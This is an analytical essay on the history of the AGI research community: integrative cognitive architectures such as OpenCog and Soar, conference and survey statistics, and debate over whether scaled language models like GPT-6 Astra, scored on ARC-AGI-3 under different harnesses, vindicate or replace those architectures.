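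Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. But in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of programming language for the programs can make AIXI behave very badly, so "unbiased" is doubtful. The more obvious problem is that no computer can run AIXI, because there is no general way to find out which programs will ever produce an output. A restricted version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but a limit of just 100 bits still allows about 10^30 programs. At AGI-08 Sergey Pankov presented a computable approximation, and in 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues described another that learned small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

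AIXI challenges the case for integrative architectures because it suggests that general intelligence has no essential parts. Goertzel replied that such theories mainly describe minds with impossibly large resources, while he wanted to know what a mind with limited resources needs. This seems right to me as a reply about engineering.

But it doesn't show that the answer has to be a set of different techniques, since NARS starts from the same limits and uses only one.

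### How the community sorted its own designs

*Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel's 2014 survey for the journal, describes designs as symbolic, emergentist, hybrid or universalist. In emergentist designs, such as neural networks, abstract thought is supposed to arise from many simple units. Hybrids such as OpenCog and LIDA combine emergentist and symbolic methods. Universalist designs such as AIXI start from an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

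"Hybrid" here describes what a system contains, whereas Wang uses the word to mean a strategy for building one. His table of 13 current projects lists none as hybrid, six as integrated (including OpenCog, LIDA and Soar) and seven as unified (including NARS, AIXI and ChatGPT).

The history of Soar, which Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell created in the 1980s, supports both sides. For many years its developers tried to use as few mechanisms as possible, with one way of storing permanent knowledge and one way of learning. They later added separate memories for facts and for past episodes, and several more kinds of learning, because a single form could not make all the system's knowledge available quickly enough. Laird presented these extensions at AGI-08. Rosenbloom instead built a new architecture, Sigma, in which one mathematical formalism, the graphical model, supports all the functions.

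### What people at AGI-09 thought

Goertzel, his sociologist father Ted and the risk researcher Seth Baum surveyed 21 people at AGI-09. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) lists eleven academics, six of them doctoral students, and ten others, including a patent attorney. All but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The questions covered when four milestones would be reached, the effect of $100 billion a year in funding, whether the first AGI would have a body, and the risks.

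One question was which approach would lead to the first AGI. Respondents could choose an integrative design that combined several techniques, or one of seven specific techniques, including probability theory, logic that handles uncertainty, neural networks and a huge store of hand-entered facts. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, report that a majority favoured an integrative approach. Probability theory did best among the specific techniques, but none had strong support from more than a few people.

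This is decent evidence of opinion at the conference, but the sample was small and one of the people running the survey was the best-known advocate of integration. The wording also favored the integrative answer, since someone who liked both logic and neural networks had almost no other choice. The claim that AGI will combine techniques is also much weaker than the claim that those techniques need cognitive synergy. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AI will advance. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040.

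One respondent said that an AI might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader, a view that later developments have supported.

### What the journal and the conference published

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* accepts integrative work but doesn't require it. It invites symbolic, connectionist, statistical, evolutionary, robotic and information-theoretic work, "as well as integrative and hybrid approaches". Authors who write about one component have to explain how it bears on intelligence as a whole.

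The journal publishes very little. It nominally appears twice a year, but its website lists three articles dated 2021, one dated 2022 and two dated 2023, and its volume numbering implies that there was no 2024 volume. According to dblp's *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, Volume 5*, the December 2014 issue contained only two articles, Goertzel's survey and a review by Daqi Dong and Franklin of how different cognitive architectures carry out actions.

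The journal's most prominent contributors appeared in a debate about the definition of intelligence. In 2019, Wang had proposed that intelligence is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The second issue of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence's *Volume 11 (2020)* is a single article of commentaries by 25 named contributors, including Laird, Legg, François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton preferred John McCarthy's older definition, which is about achieving goals. The debate drew in well-known researchers from outside the community, which few of the architecture papers probably did.

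The journal returned to architectures in November 2025 with a special issue built around a 59-page memoir by Rosenbloom. *In Search of Insight* (Rosenbloom, 2025) looks back on nearly half a century of work on Soar, Sigma and the organisation of academic fields. Rosenbloom submitted it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Lebiere (2025), in *Special Issue on the Exploration of Cognitive Architectures*, praises his willingness to move from one architecture to another while keeping the insights of the first, and contrasts this with the belief in "silver bullet solutions".

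Paper titles give a rough idea of how central integration was at the conference. In dblp's *AGI 2008*, 14 of the 49 titles (29%) contain a form of "architecture", "integrate" or "hybrid", or name an integrative architecture. In the first and second volumes of dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, 10 of 72 titles (14%) do. A few titles match only by accident, such as one about the architecture of an insect's nervous system. Excluding the clearest accidental matches, the shares are 27% and 10%.

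Counting titles can also miss relevant papers. Robert Wray, James Kirk and Laird's 2025 paper on applying "cognitive design patterns" to language-model agents takes ideas from architectures but is left out of the count. Still, integration was a minority theme even in 2008, and by 2025 it appeared in fewer titles than consciousness, which appeared in 12.

### What the architectures achieved

OpenCog and its predecessor produced working software. At AGI-08, Goertzel's team described virtual animals in the online world Second Life that learned behaviours from a human teacher. In *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*, Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues (2011) described how OpenCog could control animated characters and robots. They presented this at AAAI's main conference, in a track on integrated intelligence, so mainstream researchers were not closed to the idea. The software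 also had some practical uses in language processing and signal analysis.

Soar and ACT-R, which both existed well before the AGI conferences, have a stronger record. Soar programs flew simulated aircraft in large military training exercises in the 1990s, and psychologists routinely compare the predictions of ACT-R, a model of human cognition, with how people perform in experiments. But neither architecture came close to general intelligence.

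Critics complained that the architectures had no shared benchmarks and did not scale. Iuliia Kotseruba and John Tsotsos reviewed 84 cognitive architectures in 2018 and found that adequate testing and comparison were largely missing. Insiders agreed with much of this. In *From here to AGI* (2014), Goertzel and Yu wrote that complex AGI architectures remained "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

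Goertzel replied that there may be no rigorous test of partial progress that would convince sceptics and be impossible to pass with a specialised system. He argued that his team could judge its own progress without one, and he preferred a broad range of preschool tasks. He has a point about specialised systems, but synergy should be measurable even in an unfinished system. For instance, researchers could switch off ECAN and measure how much longer PLN takes to solve the same problems. Goertzel conceded in 2017 that nobody had yet systematically studied the synergy between two of OpenCog's processes, clustering and blending. Without such experiments, it is hard to tell whether OpenCog fell short because it was incomplete or because the idea was wrong.

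The developers largely accepted the criticism about scaling. When Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected OpenCog to Torch, a deep-learning library, OpenCog proved far slower than the neural networks it was supposed to work with. This was one reason the team decided around 2020 to rebuild the system almost from scratch, as OpenCog Hyperon.

Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are themselves part of the Atomspace. A Hyperon system can therefore inspect, reason about and rewrite its own procedures, which it could not easily do if they were written in an ordinary language such as Python. Goertzel once thought that AGI researchers should resist inventing languages, because so many had ended up spending their careers on the language. He believes MeTTa is different because the team already has prototypes and knows what it wants to write.

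Hyperon was alpha software at the start of 2026. Goertzel's SingularityNET Foundation and its partners had unveiled the first alpha version at the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025, Robotics and Automation News reported. In the ASI Alliance's announcement, Goertzel said that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable", but that the framework still needed work. If the speed holds up in use, it would resolve the complaint about slowness. The complaint about testing still stands, because by early December 2026 the team does not seem to have published results comparing a complete Hyperon system with leading AI models on a common benchmark.

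## How attention moved after deep learning, 2012 to 2026

The AGI community met the people behind the new learning methods early. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), gave a keynote at the 2010 conference in Lugano. Google hosted the 2011 conference, and Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote on deep learning at the 2014 conference in Quebec City.

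By then deep learning had already had its breakthrough. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and got five guesses at each. Their network, which had learned from examples what to look for, missed 15.3 percent of the photographs, while the next best entry missed 26.2 percent.

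This did not threaten integrative architectures at first, because a better vision program could serve as a better module, and Goertzel already planned to attach a deep-learning system to OpenCog. The threat came later, when similar networks began to do the work of the other modules too.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", moved into the mainstream by another route. He wrote his doctoral thesis in Lugano under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and then went to University College London, where he met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014. Like the AGI community, DeepMind aimed to build a general system, but it combined deep learning with reinforcement learning. One early result was a program that learned to play Atari games. Hutter joined the company in 2019. The AGI community's closest link to a large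 laboratory was therefore through its mathematicians, whose ideal agent, AIXI, had no specialised parts.

### Counting papers

The AGI conference has met every year since 2008, and dblp's *Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* lists its meetings from Memphis to Reykjavik. NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference, was already larger in 2009 and is now far larger.

| Year | AGI conference papers | NeurIPS papers (approximate) | NeurIPS papers per AGI paper |
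|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2009 | 46 | 260 | 6 |
| 2015 | 41 | 400 | 10 |
| 2025 | 72 | 5,290 | 73 |

Between 2009 and 2025, the AGI conference grew by a little over half and NeurIPS grew about twentyfold, though the 2009 AGI figure includes position papers and the 2025 NeurIPS figure covers only the main track. The great majority of people who came into AI after 2012 seem never to have gone to the AGI conference, and the figures show no sign that its existing authors left.

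Paper counts are only a rough measure of attention, though. Most NeurIPS papers are about narrower problems than general intelligence, so the two conferences compete for only some papers. Researchers can also publish at both, as Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber have. The counts also don't measure how many machine-learning researchers read papers on cognitive architectures, or took ideas from them, without attending the AGI conference.

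### The name spread without the programme

The conference stayed small, but its name for the goal became famous. OpenAI, founded in 2015, made AGI its mission. Its charter, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. The roadmap took a similar goal from Nils Nilsson, but he wanted a single system, while the charter's wording would also cover a large collection of systems that each did a few jobs.

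Other companies used the term AGI more loosely. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". According to Tech Policy Press, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. This definition is precise, but a very profitable narrow product could meet it.

In 2025, two journalists described how the term AGI had spread. Steven Levy's Wired article *The Man Who Invented AGI* traces it to Mark Gubrud's obscure 1997 paper. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), in MIT Technology Review, argues that belief in AGI has elements of magical thinking and serves the strategic and financial interests of large technology companies. Those interests may explain why executives like the word, but they have little bearing on whether the companies' systems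 are general, since a company can profit from a true claim.

The integrative programme did not spread with the name, probably in large part because scaling was easier to fund. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as they increased its size, provided it also had enough data and training. The error was roughly proportional to *N*^(−0.076), where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters, so a network ten times as large would have an error about 16 percent lower. This gave companies some reason to expect that a much more expensive model would be better, although they could not use the formula to predict which new abilities it would have.

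OpenCog could not offer such a curve. Goertzel expected its parts to help one another properly only once most of them were in place, so an investor could not estimate the return on putting in ten times as much money.

Sutton made a more general argument for scaling in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems, and general methods that could use more computing power had repeatedly overtaken those systems. His argument counts against designing a mind module by module, but less strongly against an architecture made of a few learned parts. Sutton's own designs for agents include a memory, a model of the world and a planner.

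ChatGPT brought the new approach to the public's attention in November 2022. The following year, Microsoft researchers declared that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Scientific American reports that the term appeared more and more often in press releases, interviews and computer science papers. Wang complains that many people now take "AGI" and "LLM" (large language model) to mean the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives. He blames the media and large companies.

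### The conference in 2025 and 2026

AGI-25 met in Reykjavik in August 2025. Sutton returned as a keynote speaker, 15 years after Lugano. The other speakers included Goertzel, Joscha Bach, Kristinn Thórisson, the biologist Michael Levin and Tatiana Shavrina, a research manager at Meta. Shavrina was the only one of the twelve listed speakers with a job at a big technology company. Several of the others work on biology or consciousness.

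The AGI Conference reports a yearly audience of over 500, including people who watch online. Its four prizes for papers totaled $3,500 in 2025, and the largest, worth $1,250, is still named after Ray Kurzweil.

The organisers advertised AGI-26 under the slogan "The People Who Defined AGI. On One Stage", above 16 names, including Sutton, Bengio, François Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Further down, they described ten of the 16 as past guests of the series, so the list should not be taken as that year's speakers. They also advertised work on cognitive architectures, reinforcement learning, the science of mind and systems that combine neural networks with symbols. The event had an Investor Day, which would have seemed out of place at the small academic meeting of 2008.

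The community's funding has also changed. AAAI and Kurzweil sponsored AGI-09. SingularityNET, the blockchain-based AI organisation that Goertzel started in 2017, has since become a major supporter, and the AGI Society takes donations in digital assets. This funding doesn't depend on the approval of mainstream AI, but it ties the community's budget more closely to the market for digital assets and to an organisation run by the Society's chairman. It also doesn't signal acceptance by the wider profession, as AAAI's sponsorship had in a small way.

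### GPT-6 Astra and the Society's report

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." Marcus answered within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not.

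The AGI Society joined the argument on 10 September with its own report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The Society objected that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It therefore collected tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared Astra's published results with them.

The tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game to recent benchmarks for software agents. They include two that the roadmap had used, the coffee test and Nilsson's employment test. Another consists of ten tasks that Marcus chose with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society states what each test evaluates and what evidence exists for Astra. For Turing's test, for instance, it lists only evidence from earlier GPT models.

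The Society finds that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It considers Astra's results evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on others. The scores it cites are uneven, with 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer.

It also treats different systems separately. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof was still open to independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. The Society counts this as evidence of what OpenAI can build, but doesn't credit Astra with the discovery. That is the right way to treat a claim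 about one named model, but the distinction matters less to someone asking how close the industry is to AGI, because a company can connect several models.

Forrester, a consultancy, argues instead that a basic, barely competent AGI has arrived. It accuses the critics of raising the standard for AGI as systems improve, and notes that several of Marcus's ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. That complaint is fair for some of the tasks, such as writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which hardly any human can do.

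### Two scores for one model

The most informative evidence in the Society's report comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for Astra of 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another.

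The two set-ups use different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what information is kept from one request to the next (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

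ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did without the adapter at maximum effort. The 99.9 percent run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the 62.7 percent run. Most of the failures under the standard harness therefore seem to have come from lost information. The odd result at the bottom of the middle column fits this explanation, since a model that does no hidden reasoning has none to lose between moves. However, ARC Prize does not say that this is the cause.

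Constantin's headline still overstates the harness's contribution. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the standard harness. Replacing Sol with the newer model raised the score by about 55 points with the same harness, and changing the harness added another 37. Sol's score with the adapter would help separate the two effects, because good memory may help a weaker model much less.

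With the adapter, Astra also learned quickly, needing fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim AGI, essentially because the games are deterministic and closed, unlike the real world.

### Whether learning replaced the architectures

On one reading of these events, scaled learning achieved abilities that the architectures had been aiming at, without using their designs. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra can explore an unfamiliar game, infer its rules, remember them and plan. OpenCog was supposed to do this through separate processes that shared a memory, but no complete version of OpenCog has shown anything comparable.

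Wang replies that abilities are not the right measure. He thinks people who see LLMs as the path to AGI define it as solving every problem that humans can solve, which he considers too centred on human behaviour. He also warns that claims that a system has a capability often rest on only one instance of it. For example, formalising the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show that Astra can formalise any proof in the mathematical literature, which is another of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks.

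Wang defines intelligence as adapting when knowledge and resources are insufficient. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that, since the player starts without the rules and gets credit for using few actions, so Astra's result is harder for him to dismiss than an exam score would be. His better objection is that the benchmark does not measure whether playing one game makes Astra better at the next. In the standard harness, Astra's notes last for only one game, whereas NARS is meant to keep revising its beliefs for as long as it runs.

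Goertzel had made a bolder prediction in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), where he argued that incremental improvement would not take LLMs to human-level AGI with a realistic amount of computing power. He traced many of their weaknesses to features missing from their architecture. He still thought they could be important parts of a larger system, the role he intends for them in Hyperon.

Many academics shared his doubts at the time. In an AAAI survey published in March 2025, over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said much the same about LLMs a month earlier. These opinions predate Astra by a year and a half, so they are poor evidence about what the methods of 2026 can do. But Astra hasn't simply refuted them, because developers also extended training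 by reinforcement learning and gave models better tools and memory, in addition to enlarging the models of early 2025.

The opposing reading is that these additions show the integrators were right after all. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was delighted that Astra "explicitly" builds symbolic models of the games, since he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. ARC Prize had found Astra's notes full of a compact algebra it had invented, which recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. Marcus did not think this proved AGI, and he said the key question was how robust the ability is. A speaker at the World Science Festival claimed more broadly that most recent progress had come from the harness, and that "that harness is really symbolic AI", with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters.

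The broader claim doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 results very well. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which forces it to rely on explicit notes. The adapter mainly adds the model's own opaque reasoning, which is very different from a readable symbolic memory. The jump to 99.9 percent is strong evidence that memory matters, but weak evidence that the memory has to be symbolic. Astra may use the same algebra in its hidden reasoning, in which case symbols would explain more of the improvement, but ARC Prize could not see that reasoning.

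A separate experiment gives the integrators more support. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For each game, Astra built its own board parsers, game models, search algorithms, planners and stores of notes. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat, one to predict patrols and one to check its predictions against what it observed. As described, this looks a lot like an integrative architecture, with separate modules for perception, memory, prediction and planning working on one problem.

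But no person designed those modules or the connections between them. In all three of Wang's strategies, researchers build the system, and he classes ChatGPT as unified because it extends a single technique. Astra in PRO-LONG is unified in that sense until it meets a hard game, when it assembles a hybrid for that game. Adams and colleagues had allowed for something like this in 2012, when they changed the roadmap's requirements so that a system could alter its own structure as long as no programmer made the changes.

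The result supports the integrators' view that a general system benefits from combining several functions, and even several techniques, but it counts against the belief that people must first work out how to divide up a mind and join the pieces. Goertzel could answer that a designed architecture such as Hyperon would do the same things more reliably, or keep what it learned from one game to the next. To show this, his team would have to run Hyperon on the same games, with and without an LLM inside it.
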